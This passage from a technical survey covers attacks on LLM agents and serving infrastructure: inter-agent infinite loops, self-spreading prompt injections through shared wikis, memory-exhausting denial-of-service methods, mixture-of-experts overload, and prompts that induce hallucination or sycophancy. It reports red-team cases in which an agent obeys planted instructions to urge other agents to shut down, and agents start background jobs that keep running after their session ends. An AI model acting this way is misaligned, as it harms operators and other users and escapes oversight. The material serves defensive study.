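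|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 52% | 92% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 41% | 76% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30% | 31% | 36% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 44% | 54% | 53% |

CORBA clearly did better than the simpler instruction on GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, but slightly worse on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The GPT-3.5 gap was much larger in AutoGen groups of five, where CORBA blocked 22% of agents and the simpler instruction blocked 74%. GPT-3.5 may have copied the message too unreliably for it to spread. If so, agents that follow instructions more accurately would spread it better, unless they also recognise it as pointless. The experiment used old models and can't show which effect is stronger in current ones.

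CORBA's effect also depended on how the agents were connected. In a star, where all the agents communicate through a central one, it blocked 92% to 98% of them, usually within about four turns. In randomly connected groups, it blocked 67% to 75% and took about six turns.

How far a message spreads depends heavily on how many others each agent can write to. As a rough estimate, if each affected agent writes to k others and each recipient complies with probability p, it affects k × p more agents on average, and the message spreads as long as k × p is above 1. In a group of ten where everyone reads everything, k is 9, so even if only 30% of recipients comply, each affected agent affects 2.7 others at first. Stopping the spread in this group by lowering p would require the models to refuse about nine times out of ten, whereas an operator can reduce k by limiting which agents each one can write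 to.

A turn limit on each agent doesn't stop a loop between agents if every incoming message starts a new run. With ten agents and a limit of 20 turns, each round of messages can cause 200 turns, and the next round starts counting from zero. The count has to cover the whole conversation or travel with the message. Internet data packets use the second method. Each packet carries a number that every router reduces by one, and the packet is discarded when the number reaches zero. Hou and colleagues found 14 conversations between agents, in 13 projects, that had no effective turn limit and could run on even without an attack.

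### How long two agents kept talking

The best-known example of such a conversation needs a correction. It comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of OpenClaw agents misbehave. The agents had their own email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord. The paper reported in February 2026 that two of them, Ash and Flux, had exchanged messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. A researcher who owned neither agent had told each to answer whatever the other posted and ask a follow-up question.

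In the later web version of *Agents of Chaos*, the exchange lasts about one hour on 8 February and ends when the agents stop their own scheduled jobs. This version no longer includes the figure of 60,000 tokens. The team has been checking its text against the chat and session records and collects proposed corrections on a page called *Suggestions*.

Both versions also describe an earlier accident, in which two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly and a worried owner shut one of them down. A person had actually been stepping in every few messages and making the agents write more. The accident gave the team the idea for the deliberate test. The team doesn't report any such prompting in the exchange between Ash and Flux.

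Even the original figure of 60,000 tokens would cost only $1.20 if all of them were output from Opus 5.5. To run up a large bill this way, an attacker would need longer messages, more agents or a much longer conversation.

In one of the other three attempts to cause a loop, a researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, concluded that the files were stable and stopped. In another, Ash and Flux compared notes on their projects, and Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a twin. Flux sorted out the confusion after about six minutes and ended the conversation.

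In the remaining attempt, a researcher asked Ash to write the time of its latest check into a file and then watch that file for changes, so that checking would itself change the file. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete, rather than looping itself. Later, during the relay, Flux created a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. A limit on the agent's turns can't stop programs like these, because they can keep running after the agent's own run has ended normally.

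A scheduled job uses tokens if it wakes a model, but not if it only runs a script that checks a file. By default, OpenClaw wakes its agent every 30 minutes to look for anything that needs attention. If the agent reads 20,000 tokens at each check, it reads 960,000 over the day's 48 checks. That costs $3.84 a day at Opus 5.5's input price, or about $115 a month. Caching wouldn't help, because Anthropic's standard cache entries expire after five minutes, well before the next check. After a test, a defender should therefore list the scheduled jobs and background processes on the machine as well as read the agent's final message. Each job needs an end date or an owner who will notice that it is still running.

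An agent's promise to stop doesn't reliably end a loop either. In another of the team's tests, a researcher blamed Ash for a breach of privacy until it agreed to leave the chat server and refused to answer other people. This was an availability attack that used hardly any computation. But Ash had no way to ignore incoming messages. It said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, and replied again whenever someone new addressed it.

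### Output that returns through shared documents

Agents can form a loop without writing to each other. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe one way this can happen, which they call the Viral Agent Loop, in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents. One agent reads a planted instruction that leads it to write text containing the same instruction to a place such as a wiki or a code repository. Another agent later retrieves the text while doing something else, follows the instruction and writes it somewhere new. Each agent uses only its legitimate permissions. The survey reports no new experiment, but it cites earlier work in which an email assistant forwarded a self-copying prompt to other assistants.

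An incident in *Agents of Chaos* shows part of this path in practice. According to The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email*, someone without authority over the agent Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash's memory file linked to the document on a site where that person could still edit it. They later added invented holidays with prescribed behaviour, including one on which Ash was supposed to persuade other agents to shut down. Ash followed the new instructions and, without being asked, shared the document with another agent.

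The incident shows that an attacker can change an agent's instructions long after the agent has accepted them, and that the agent may pass them on. It wasn't an endless loop, and the document didn't copy itself. On that particular holiday, the attacker aimed to take other people's agents out of service.

Paths like this are the hardest to find by reading code. IAL-Scan examines one project at a time, and two agents that interact through a public wiki may belong to different companies and share no code. Each run can be short, cheap and within its limits while the exchange continues for months. A defender can at least list every place that an agent both reads from and writes to, along with everyone else who can write there.

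Yang and colleagues propose marking all outside text as untrusted and tracking it as the agent works. If a run that has read such text tries to send an email or change a repository, the software blocks the action until a person approves it or the text has been cleaned. This would break the loop at the point where it spreads, but it would interrupt much ordinary work, since answering an email means reading untrusted text and then sending a reply. The marks are also easy to lose, because a model that paraphrases a document produces new text without them. A simpler measure is to keep the places an agent reads separate from those it writes to, but an agent that maintains a wiki has to read and write in the same place.

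## Keeping one user's load from slowing everyone else

So far, the cost of a runaway reply or an endless loop has mostly fallen on whoever pays for it. On a shared server, either one can also slow other customers' requests, because they use the same accelerators. Research teams have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about how easily this happens, and some arithmetic about memory explains much of the difference.

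### What a long reply takes from a server

A reply takes up memory in the KV cache, which holds the server's intermediate results for every token in the context. The cache is named after the "keys" and "values" that the model's attention heads use to look up earlier tokens. The memory it needs is:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per value

The factor of 2 counts one key and one value. Qwen3-8B, an open model used in several of the experiments below, has 36 layers and 8 KV heads of size 128, and normally stores each number in 2 bytes. Each token therefore takes 147,456 bytes, or about 147 kB, and a reply of 32,768 tokens needs 4.8 GB by the time it ends.

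Suppose the model runs on one 48 GB card and the serving software is allowed to use 90% of the card's memory, or about 43 GB. The model's 8.2 billion parameters take up 16 GB, and the remaining 27 GB or so can hold about 180,000 tokens. That is enough for five replies of 32,768 tokens, but a sixth would run out of room before it finished. The same space could hold 120 ordinary exchanges of 1,500 tokens each.

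Requests also share the accelerator's time. At each step, the server produces one token for every request in the current batch. Older systems started a batch together and waited for its longest reply before starting the next, so one runaway reply held up every request behind it. Current servers use continuous batching, which admits a new request whenever one finishes. If a server's batch has 16 places and endless replies occupy eight, short requests can still pass through the other eight.

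New requests wait in a queue, usually in order of arrival, until the server has a free place and enough memory. If the request at the front doesn't fit, many servers don't check the requests behind it, so a one-line question that would fit can be stuck behind a long document. This is called head-of-line blocking.

Replies use more memory as they grow, so memory can also run out partway through them. The server then preempts a request, meaning it removes the request from the batch, frees its memory and resumes it later. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, normally preempts the request it admitted last. Older versions copy that request's KV cache to the computer's main memory, while newer ones discard it and later reprocess the whole text, including everything the model had written.

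### Two results that seem to conflict

Li and colleagues tested their ThinkTrap prompts on their own server, which ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They sent 100 prompts at ten a minute and allowed replies of up to 32,768 tokens. Each prompt kept the server busy for around four minutes. Memory use on the busiest card rose from under 4 GB to 8 GB, and many requests failed or timed out after the 80th prompt. Li and colleagues report that ThinkTrap can cut a service's throughput to 1% of normal and make users wait up to 100 times as long.

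By contrast, *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that long replies hardly affected other users. When 50% to 75% of all requests used LoopLLM, the attack that starts a repetitive loop, ordinary users waited about 3% to 5.7% longer for the first token and about 7% longer for each token after that.

| | Li and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
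| Hardware | Four RTX 2080 Ti cards, a consumer model from 2018 with 11 GB each | One L40S data-centre card with 48 GB |
| Software | Transformers, a general-purpose library for running models | vLLM, with continuous batching and 16 places |
| Load | Ten hostile requests a minute | 50–75% of requests hostile, with no rate given |
| Outcome | Severe slowdown, then failures | Slightly longer waits |

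It isn't clear which machine produced the 1% figure. The introduction to the ThinkTrap study describes 16 Ascend accelerators receiving five hostile requests a minute, but the detailed experiments used other hardware and ten requests a minute. The account of those experiments also doesn't mention separate requests from ordinary users, so the effect on them is an inference from how slow the server became.

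Ten requests a minute can be a heavy load if the replies are long. If each reply is 4,096 tokens, the server must generate 683 tokens a second, and if each is 32,768 tokens, it must generate nearly 5,500. Wang and colleagues' server took about 35 milliseconds per token in their main tests when it was not under attack. At that speed, 16 simultaneous replies produce about 460 tokens a second, so ThinkTrap prompts could have overloaded this server as well.

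Li and colleagues' server was far slower. It stayed stable when they limited replies to 128 tokens but slowed significantly at 256. If every reply reached the limit, those loads were only 21 and 43 tokens a second, so the server's total capacity was probably between the two. Wang and colleagues' server could generate about that many tokens a second for a single request, which suggests that Li and colleagues' server gained little or nothing from batching.

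Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that a hostile request, however long its reply, delays an ordinary one by at most the time taken to read the hostile request divided by the number of places. With 16 places and a reading time of 100 milliseconds, the delay is at most 6.25 milliseconds. But the proof assumes that the server is keeping up with demand and has spare memory, and long replies make both less likely. On average, the number of requests in progress equals their arrival rate multiplied by how long each one lasts. If ten requests arrive each minute and each lasts four minutes, the server would need 40 places on average, not 16.

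### What happens when memory runs out

Wang and colleagues' later tests support this explanation. The table below gives ordinary users' average time to first token, in seconds, on two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. The bottom row is for Fill and Squeeze, an attack they designed to exhaust the server's memory. The other attacks sent prompts that elicit long replies at fixed intervals, regardless of how full the server was.

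| Attack | Qwen3-8B, vLLM | Gemma 3 12B, vLLM | Qwen3-8B, SGLang | Gemma 3 12B, SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.13 | not reported | not reported |
| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 201.03 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 12.65 | 267.30 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 6.74 | 174.79 |
| Fill and Squeeze | 11.05 | 97.83 | 42.40 | 212.44 |

Long replies alone did considerable harm in several of these tests. In the test of LoopLLM on Qwen3-8B, served with vLLM, the average wait was 12 times as long as normal, and the slowest 1% of ordinary requests waited about a minute. vLLM preempted requests 1,104 times, so its memory was full. The earlier rise of 3% to 5.7% applies to a server that still had room.

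SGLang can stop admitting requests even sooner because it reserves space for up to 4,096 future tokens for each one. On a card with room for 180,000 tokens, 44 requests can reserve all the space while much of the memory is still empty. On Gemma, LoopLLM caused longer waits than Fill and Squeeze did, so an attacker may not need to know anything about the server's memory.

Miao and colleagues also report that the Chatter Attack slowed a server with an A800 accelerator and, in extreme cases, exhausted the server and stopped the service.

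Fill and Squeeze works in two stages. The attacker first uses long replies to fill the KV cache until new requests get stuck in the queue, then adds small amounts of work to keep the server preempting and restoring requests. In the second stage, a few extra tokens can force the server to process thousands again. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, the first stage alone raised the average wait to 3.6 seconds, compared with 12.1 seconds for the full attack.

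The paper's headline figure, a 742-fold increase, comes from Gemma, which went from 0.13 seconds to 97.83. The attack needed 302 requests, which would have cost $0.67 at the token prices the researchers assumed. It cost about 40% less at busy times, when ordinary traffic had already filled part of the memory.

A ratio like 742 is high largely because the normal wait is short, as with the 6,000-fold slowdown of Microsoft's translator. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes an attack on systems that pass a request to a shared resource when a model isn't confident of its answer. Under attack, the slowest 1% of ordinary requests took at least 1.6 to 1.7 seconds in all four traffic patterns, but this was anywhere from 2.26 to 12.8 times the normal figure for the pattern. An operator should therefore set a limit in seconds on how long users may wait, and test against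 it.

Even when the queue is moving, long replies slow down the others in their batch, because the accelerator has to read the whole KV cache at every step. *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (2026) describes this as a burden that long jobs place on short ones. The slowdown also lets a customer estimate how full the server is by timing the gaps between tokens, and the Fill and Squeeze attack relies on such estimates. Sending output in larger pieces makes the estimates less accurate, but the text then appears less smoothly for readers.

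Wang and colleagues discuss several other countermeasures, most of which they didn't test:

- A limit on how much KV cache one customer can hold prevents that customer from filling the memory.
- Letting small requests overtake one that doesn't fit removes most head-of-line blocking, though an attacker could send small requests to fill the gaps.
- Preempting the request that uses the most memory, instead of the newest one, puts more of the burden on the attacker. It also penalises honest customers with long documents.
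- More accelerators raise the amount of memory an attacker has to fill. In their tests, an attack of fixed strength did much less harm with four cards than with two, and failed with eight. A stronger attack might still have worked.

None of the attacks increased waiting time on Llama 3.1 8B, which had a limit of 8,192 tokens in these tests and tended to stop early. But Wang and colleagues doubt that strict length limits will last as a defence, because customers increasingly want models to handle whole code repositories.

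### Overloading one accelerator in a mixture of experts

If a model is a mixture of experts, an attacker can also slow the server without causing long replies. Each expert layer contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Large services often spread the experts over several accelerators. All the accelerators have to finish a layer before the model can continue, so the busiest one determines how long the layer takes. Developers train the router to spread ordinary text evenly across the experts, but usually nothing enforces this once the model is in use.

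Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *RepetitionCurse* that highly repetitive input overloads a few experts, because the router sends near-identical tokens to the same ones. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token. With one expert on each of eight accelerators, ordinary text gives each accelerator about an eighth of the work. Repetitive text can give two accelerators half the work each, four times an equal share, while the other six sit idle.

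The researchers measured the effect on 13 models. With eight accelerators, batches made up entirely of hostile requests took 20% to 148% longer to produce a first token. Ordinary users have no requests in those batches but must wait for them to finish. When half the requests in each batch were hostile and the rest came from ordinary users, the first token took 7% to 65% longer.

These delays are much shorter than those from full memory, but they could still break a contract that promises a response time. Huang and colleagues calculate that if 99% of requests normally meet the promised time, the largest slowdown would reduce that to 86.4% under one traffic pattern and 96.2% under another.

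They also sent prompts of 20,000 tokens to commercial services. Kimi-Linear took an average of 14.6 seconds to return the first token for repetitive prompts, compared with 2.1 seconds for normal ones. For Llama 4 Scout, the averages were 3.9 and 2.0 seconds. The researchers timed only their own requests, so the test doesn't show how much other users were delayed. It also doesn't show whether routing was the only cause.

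A provider can reduce the imbalance by placing the vulnerable experts on different accelerators. For each expert, Huang and colleagues' method counts the vocabulary tokens that, when repeated, send more than 90% of a prompt to that expert. It then assigns each expert in turn, from highest count to lowest, to the accelerator with the lowest total count so far, keeping the number of experts on each accelerator equal.

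They compared this method with DeepSeek's load balancer, which periodically moves experts based on recent traffic. The next table shows the busiest accelerator's work for Qwen3-30B-A3B as a multiple of an even share, calculated from their simulated scores. This model has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token.

| Accelerators | Balancer that saw only ordinary traffic | Balancer that also saw the attack | Vulnerable experts separated | Lowest possible |
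|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 32 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 64 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 8 |

Separation works well on eight accelerators, but its benefit shrinks as the number grows. If every token goes to the same eight experts, at most eight accelerators have work, so on a system of 64 at least 56 must wait, wherever the experts are placed. More generally, if every token goes to the same k experts and there are D accelerators, with D larger than k, the busiest accelerator gets at least D/k times an even share of the work. Llama 4 Scout uses only one routed expert per token, so placement makes no difference. Huang and colleagues therefore advise providers to choose carefully how many accelerators they spread a model's experts over.

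### Taking turns by token count

Many services limit how many requests each customer can send per minute. Such a limit treats a 200-token request and a 30,000-token request the same, and it turns customers away even when the server is idle. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, proposed scheduling by tokens instead. Their method, the Virtual Token Counter, keeps a running total for each customer and works as follows:

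1. Every customer's counter starts at zero. The operator decides how much an input token and an output token add to it, with output normally counting for more.
2. A new request joins the queue. If the customer has no other request waiting, the scheduler raises their counter to at least the lowest counter among the customers who are waiting. If nobody is waiting, it uses the counter of the last customer to leave the queue.
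3. When the batch has room, the scheduler takes the oldest request from the customer with the lowest counter and adds the cost of the input to that counter.
4. It repeats this until the next request doesn't fit in memory.
5. After each step, it adds the cost of every new output token to the counter of the customer who receives it.

The scheduler updates the counters as tokens appear, so it doesn't need the length of a reply in advance. The adjustment in step 2 prevents customers from building up priority while they are inactive. Without it, someone returning after a month would have a very low counter and could monopolise the server until that counter caught up with the others.

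A limit of ten requests a minute counts a 20-token ThinkTrap prompt that draws a 32,768-token reply the same as an ordinary exchange with 500 input tokens and 400 output tokens. If output tokens count double, the ThinkTrap request adds 65,556 to the attacker's counter, while the ordinary exchange adds 1,300 to the other customer's. If both customers start with equal counters and always have requests waiting, the ordinary one can complete about 50 exchanges before the attacker gets another turn.

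Sheng and colleagues prove that the totals for two customers who both have requests waiting can't drift apart indefinitely. Over any period, the service they receive differs by at most:

2 × max(input weight × longest input, output weight × tokens that fit in the batch)

A similar formula gives the longest time a customer with nothing in progress can wait for their next request to start. This limit grows with the number of other customers, but not with the number of requests they send. On a 48 GB card that holds 180,000 tokens and produces 460 a second, it rises by about 13 minutes for each other customer. Typical waits should be far shorter, but the guaranteed maximum is too long for a chatbot.

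The waits can be this long because the original method never interrupts a reply and never holds back capacity that a request could use. If an attacker fills the memory when no one else is waiting, the next customer has to wait for one of the attacker's replies to finish, however low that customer's counter is.

Token counts also underestimate how much memory long replies occupy. One reply of 32,768 tokens contains as much output as 80 replies of about 410 tokens each. But a reply's memory use grows with its length, and a long reply holds its memory for more steps. Measured as memory multiplied by time, the single reply uses 80 times as much as the 80 short ones combined. *Equinox* (2025) argues that no single token count can measure fairness, and keeps one counter for users' experience and another for resource use. Sheng and colleagues' method lets the operator measure usage with any formula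 that rises with length, so it can also count later tokens more heavily.

### ThinkTrap's tests of three defences

Li and colleagues tested output caps on their four-card server. A cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference. Only a 128-token cap kept the service stable, and they considered that too short to be useful. The right cap depends on capacity, so other operators may not need one that low. At ten requests a minute, a cap of 1,024 tokens limits the attack to 171 tokens a second, well below the 460 estimated for the L40S server.

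They tested the other two defences on a much larger machine, which ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on eight Ascend 910B accelerators with 64 GB of memory each. They again sent ten hostile prompts a minute.

A repetition detector ended replies that contained too many repeated four-token sequences. It helped only slightly, and the service still collapsed after dozens of prompts. ThinkTrap replies often repeat an idea in different words, which this kind of detector misses. Checking every reply also reduced throughput from the start.

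The number of prompts is consistent with memory running out. A Llama model of this size needs about 328 kB of memory per token, so a 32,768-token reply needs 10.7 GB. If this test allowed replies that long, about 34 of them would have filled the memory left after loading the model.

The third defence was a version of the Virtual Token Counter that does interrupt replies. A request could write 1,024 tokens, after which the scheduler saved its state and moved it behind the other waiting requests. With one attacker, this kept the service running. (One passage in the study says that the scheduler ended replies at the limit instead of pausing them. If so, part of the benefit came from a 1,024-token cap.)

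This protection disadvantaged honest users with long tasks. A reply of 32,768 tokens needs 32 turns, and Li and colleagues report frequent interruptions to mathematical problem-solving and robot planning. Saving the state also takes time and space. If a server instead discarded the state at each pause and recomputed it afterwards, it would have to reprocess about 508,000 tokens during that one reply. An operator could use longer turns or interrupt replies only when others are waiting, which would reduce the burden at quiet times. Li and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that there is no easy fix yet.

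### Attackers with many accounts

Li and colleagues warn that several attackers sending long requests together could still congest the queue. Fair scheduling divides the server among accounts, so an attacker can get a larger share by opening more accounts. With ten busy honest customers and one attacking account, each gets about 9% of the server. If the attacker uses 90 accounts, each account gets 1%, and the ten honest customers get 10% in total.

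A provider can make extra accounts less useful by treating accounts that share a payment method or organisation as one customer. Sheng and colleagues' scheduler can also give some customers a larger share of capacity, so a provider could give new or free accounts a small one.

Memory quotas need the same grouping. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes dividing the KV cache on shared office machines among departments, then among each department's users. This would stop one department from filling the memory, but fixed quotas can waste space and block legitimate work. If ten customers split the 180,000 tokens in the earlier example equally, each would have 18,000, so none could get a 32,768-token reply even if the server were otherwise empty.

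*Preserving Admission Responsibility in Multi-Tenant Large Language Model Prefix Caches* (2026) addresses a related problem in prompt caching. One group of customers can fill the shared cache with its own text and push out other groups' text, which the server must then process again at those groups' expense. The proposed system, PrefixShield, records which group created each entry but uses that record only when space runs short. Groups can therefore use spare capacity freely, without fixed quotas.

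### When one customer's errors block another

Customers can also affect each other through a gateway, a program that routes requests from many users to several deployments of a model. When a deployment returns an error, a gateway may stop using it for a few seconds. This makes sense if the deployment is broken, but not if one customer has used up a limit that others haven't reached.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooldown Landmines*, tested this on the popular gateway LiteLLM. A customer with an ordinary key could cause rate-limit errors that made the gateway exclude working deployments for everyone. In one test, the deployments were accepting requests again within three seconds, but the gateway went on refusing another customer for at least nine. In another, bursts that took up about 1.5% of the attacker's time led the gateway to refuse 148 of the victim's 219 requests. (That test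 placed no limit on how much the attacker could send.)

This attack doesn't need long replies, and one version used requests that the gateway rejected before they reached a model, so scheduling by tokens wouldn't prevent it. Gao, Chen and colleagues changed the gateway so that a rate-limit error blocks a deployment only for the customer who caused it, while a genuine fault still blocks it for everyone. After the deployments had recovered, the original gateway sent 54 of the victim's 60 requests to a backup, and the modified one sent none. But the modified gateway made more futile attempts when customers did share an exhausted limit, because each of them had to discover it separately.

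## Testing whether input can force invented or meaningless answers

Replies can be worthless even when a server shares its capacity fairly and returns every reply on time. An attacker can try to make them worthless using only the text of a conversation. Researchers have studied four ways to do this: optimised strings of nonsense, false details planted in a question, pressure to change an answer, and long irrelevant text that crowds out the relevant text.

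Models also give worthless answers when nobody is attacking them. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) presents a proof that every computable language model hallucinates on some inputs. Because the proof constructs a set of "correct" answers to differ from the model's, it shows that some errors are unavoidable, but not how common they are on real questions. A tester therefore has to measure how many more useless answers hostile input causes than ordinary input does.

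### Nonsense strings

An adversarial example is an input altered, often only slightly, to make a model fail. In *LLM Lies*, Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) were the first to argue explicitly that hallucinations are a kind of adversarial example. They took questions that a model answered correctly and wrote a false answer to each, such as the claim that Barry Diller founded Apple. A search program then calculated which token replacements would make the false answer more probable, tried a random selection of them, kept the best prompt and repeated these steps. It started either from the real question, replacing only some of its tokens, or from random tokens.

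This table shows how often the model gave the chosen false answer:

| Starting point | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| The real question | 92% | 54% |
| 20 random tokens | 81% | 31% |

With 30 random tokens, the rate on Llama 2 rose to 65%. All these rates are multiples of 1/26, so the test set probably had only 26 questions. If so, the 31% rate is 8 out of 26, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 50%.

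Yao and colleagues support their case with a proof about attention. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the input tokens, with weights that add up to 1. If an attacker could make all of those vectors equal to the vector for a chosen token, the average would also equal that vector. The proof is correct, but it assumes the attacker can replace the whole input with arbitrary numbers. Someone typing a prompt has to use real tokens, and the proof doesn't show that a suitable string of them exists.

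Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, searched for 20-token strings that would make Vicuna and Llama 2 models write 800 chosen sentences. They succeeded between 13% and 81% of the time, depending on the model and the type of sentence. The average string contained about two tokens from its target sentence. Strings aimed at Wikipedia sentences often contained pieces of the word "Wikipedia", although the sentences themselves never did. The strings therefore seem to work partly as hints about the topic and the source. When the target was a sequence of random tokens, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time, so this method is much better at producing fluent text than specific gibberish.

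The strings are also fragile. Removing or replacing a single token broke over 70% of those that had worked, and removing punctuation broke 97%.

Yao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the chosen falsehood, which makes it an integrity attack. This measure is too strict for availability, since a reply about the wrong subject is also useless. It may also be too generous, because in two of the published examples Llama 2 stated the falsehood and then corrected it. In another, its answer to the original question was already wrong, saying that the South Pole divides the Earth into hemispheres.

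As a defence, Yao and colleagues propose refusing to answer when the model is too unsure how to begin. They measure this with entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of each possible first token. If one token has nearly all the probability, H is close to zero. With natural logarithms, five equally likely tokens give an H of about 1.6, the threshold the team highlights. At that threshold, the model still answered every ordinary question but refused 46% of the prompts built from random tokens and 62% of those built from real questions.

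The defence therefore missed about half the attacks, and an attacker who knew about it could search for strings that also keep the entropy low. The ordinary questions were easy factual ones, whose answers mostly have an obvious first word. A poem can begin in many ways, so the same threshold might block legitimate creative requests.

Both studies used small open models from 2023 and needed access to their weights. These strings may transfer to other models as poorly as Engorgio's did. Operators of open models have the most reason to test for them.

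### False details planted in a question

An attacker can plant a falsehood in the input without using a search program. If the input mentions something that doesn't exist, such as an invented laboratory test, the model may explain it as if it were real.

*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 300 simulated patient cases, checked by doctors, that each contained one fabricated test, sign or medical condition. A reply counted as a hallucination if it elaborated on the fabricated detail. Across six models and several settings, the hallucination rate ranged from 50% to 82%. A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to 0 made no significant difference, which makes sense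 if the invented explanation is the model's most probable reply.

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review of tests like this one, classes these cases as unlike real use because doctors don't normally invent findings. That difference matters when estimating how often models mislead doctors by accident, but an attacker would invent findings deliberately.

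In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 orthodontic questions to five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in May and June 2026. Forty-five of the questions contained something invented, such as a non-existent bracket system named among real ones. By the broadest definition, 90% of replies contained a hallucination, but the most common fault was a citation that the researchers couldn't verify. Replies that could change a patient's treatment made up 60 of the 225 replies to questions with an invented element (27%) and 5 of the 275 replies to the others (2%).

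Part of that gap comes from the scoring rules, which could record a fabricated treatment protocol only when the question contained an invention. The comparison between types of invention is more reliable. Questions that mentioned an invented detail in passing led to serious errors 25% of the time, compared with 29% for questions directly about something invented. Making the falsehood less noticeable may therefore reduce an attack's success rate only slightly.

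Results vary widely between models. BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev that the model-ranking service Arena describes, consists of 100 questions that use real terminology but make no sense. Three models grade each reply. These are some of the rates at which models clearly rejected the question:

| Model | Clear rejection |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent | 67% |
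| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| Mistral Large | 2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the graders, and the graders agreed only about 80% of the time, so small differences mean little. The gap between 91% and 2% is far too large to be explained by these problems. Google's rate fell from one model to the next.

Extra reasoning often made models worse at rejecting nonsense. Arena suggests that reasoning training rewards models for solving whatever problem they receive, so they use a larger budget to construct an answer instead of questioning the premise. If so, a nonsense question to a reasoning model can both waste tokens and produce a worthless answer.

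Eyal Klang, one of the researchers behind the patient cases, offers another explanation in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*. He says models can treat confident medical language as true by default, and that how a claim is written affects their responses more than whether it is correct. The two explanations are compatible, and neither has much to do with a lack of knowledge. A model may be able to say that a test doesn't exist when asked directly, yet still interpret its result when the test appears in a patient's notes.

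### Pressure to change an answer

A user can also insist on a falsehood until the model accepts it. The usual explanation is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, measured the effect of insistence using about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five increasingly insistent requests: a neutral question, a request expressing tentative belief, one expressing firm belief, a request for an article supporting the claim, and a demand for an article with evidence and citations. Another model judged whether each reply agreed with the claim.

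Models agreed with false claims more often as the requests became more insistent. At the most insistent level, even with reasoning on, they failed to challenge between 37% and 70% of false claims. The next table shows accuracy averaged over all five levels. "Low" means reasoning was off or at its minimum.

| Model | False claims, low | False claims, reasoning | True claims, low | True claims, reasoning |
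|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45% | 58% | 64% | 75% |
| Qwen3 8B | 55% | 67% | 77% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60% | 66% | 80% | 77% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63% | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 73% | 70% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 74% | 87% | 86% |

Reasoning helped with false claims, but it made Qwen3 8B less accurate on true ones. These results don't necessarily contradict Arena's, because a model can check a false claim against facts it knows but has nothing to check in a meaningless question.

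Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 32B had supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model expressed doubt while reasoning. In most of those cases, it then made a small error while gathering evidence and built on that error until it reached a confident, wrong conclusion. In 43% of the replies, the model presented evidence selectively or misrepresented it. It invented evidence in about 12%, nearly always when the user had asked for an article.

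These were single requests. In a conversation, any concession stays in the context and makes further concessions more consistent with what the model has already written. Persistence helps an attacker even without that effect. If a model abandons a correct answer with probability p at each challenge, the probability that it still holds that answer after k challenges is (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 10%, that probability falls to 59% after five challenges.

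*FPCO-Dialog* (2026) is better suited to measuring this. It tests models that handle both images and text, introduces false premises from the fourth turn to the tenth, and records at each turn whether the model corrects them. These records show whether a model accepted the false premises at once or corrected them for several turns first, which a score for the last reply alone can't show.

### Long irrelevant context

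Irrelevant text can crowd out important information in two ways. In the first, the information is still in the context but gets less of the model's attention. An attention head gives each token a score, and the token's share of the attention depends on how far its score exceeds the others. If one relevant token scores s points higher than each of n − 1 irrelevant ones, its share is:

share = eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1)

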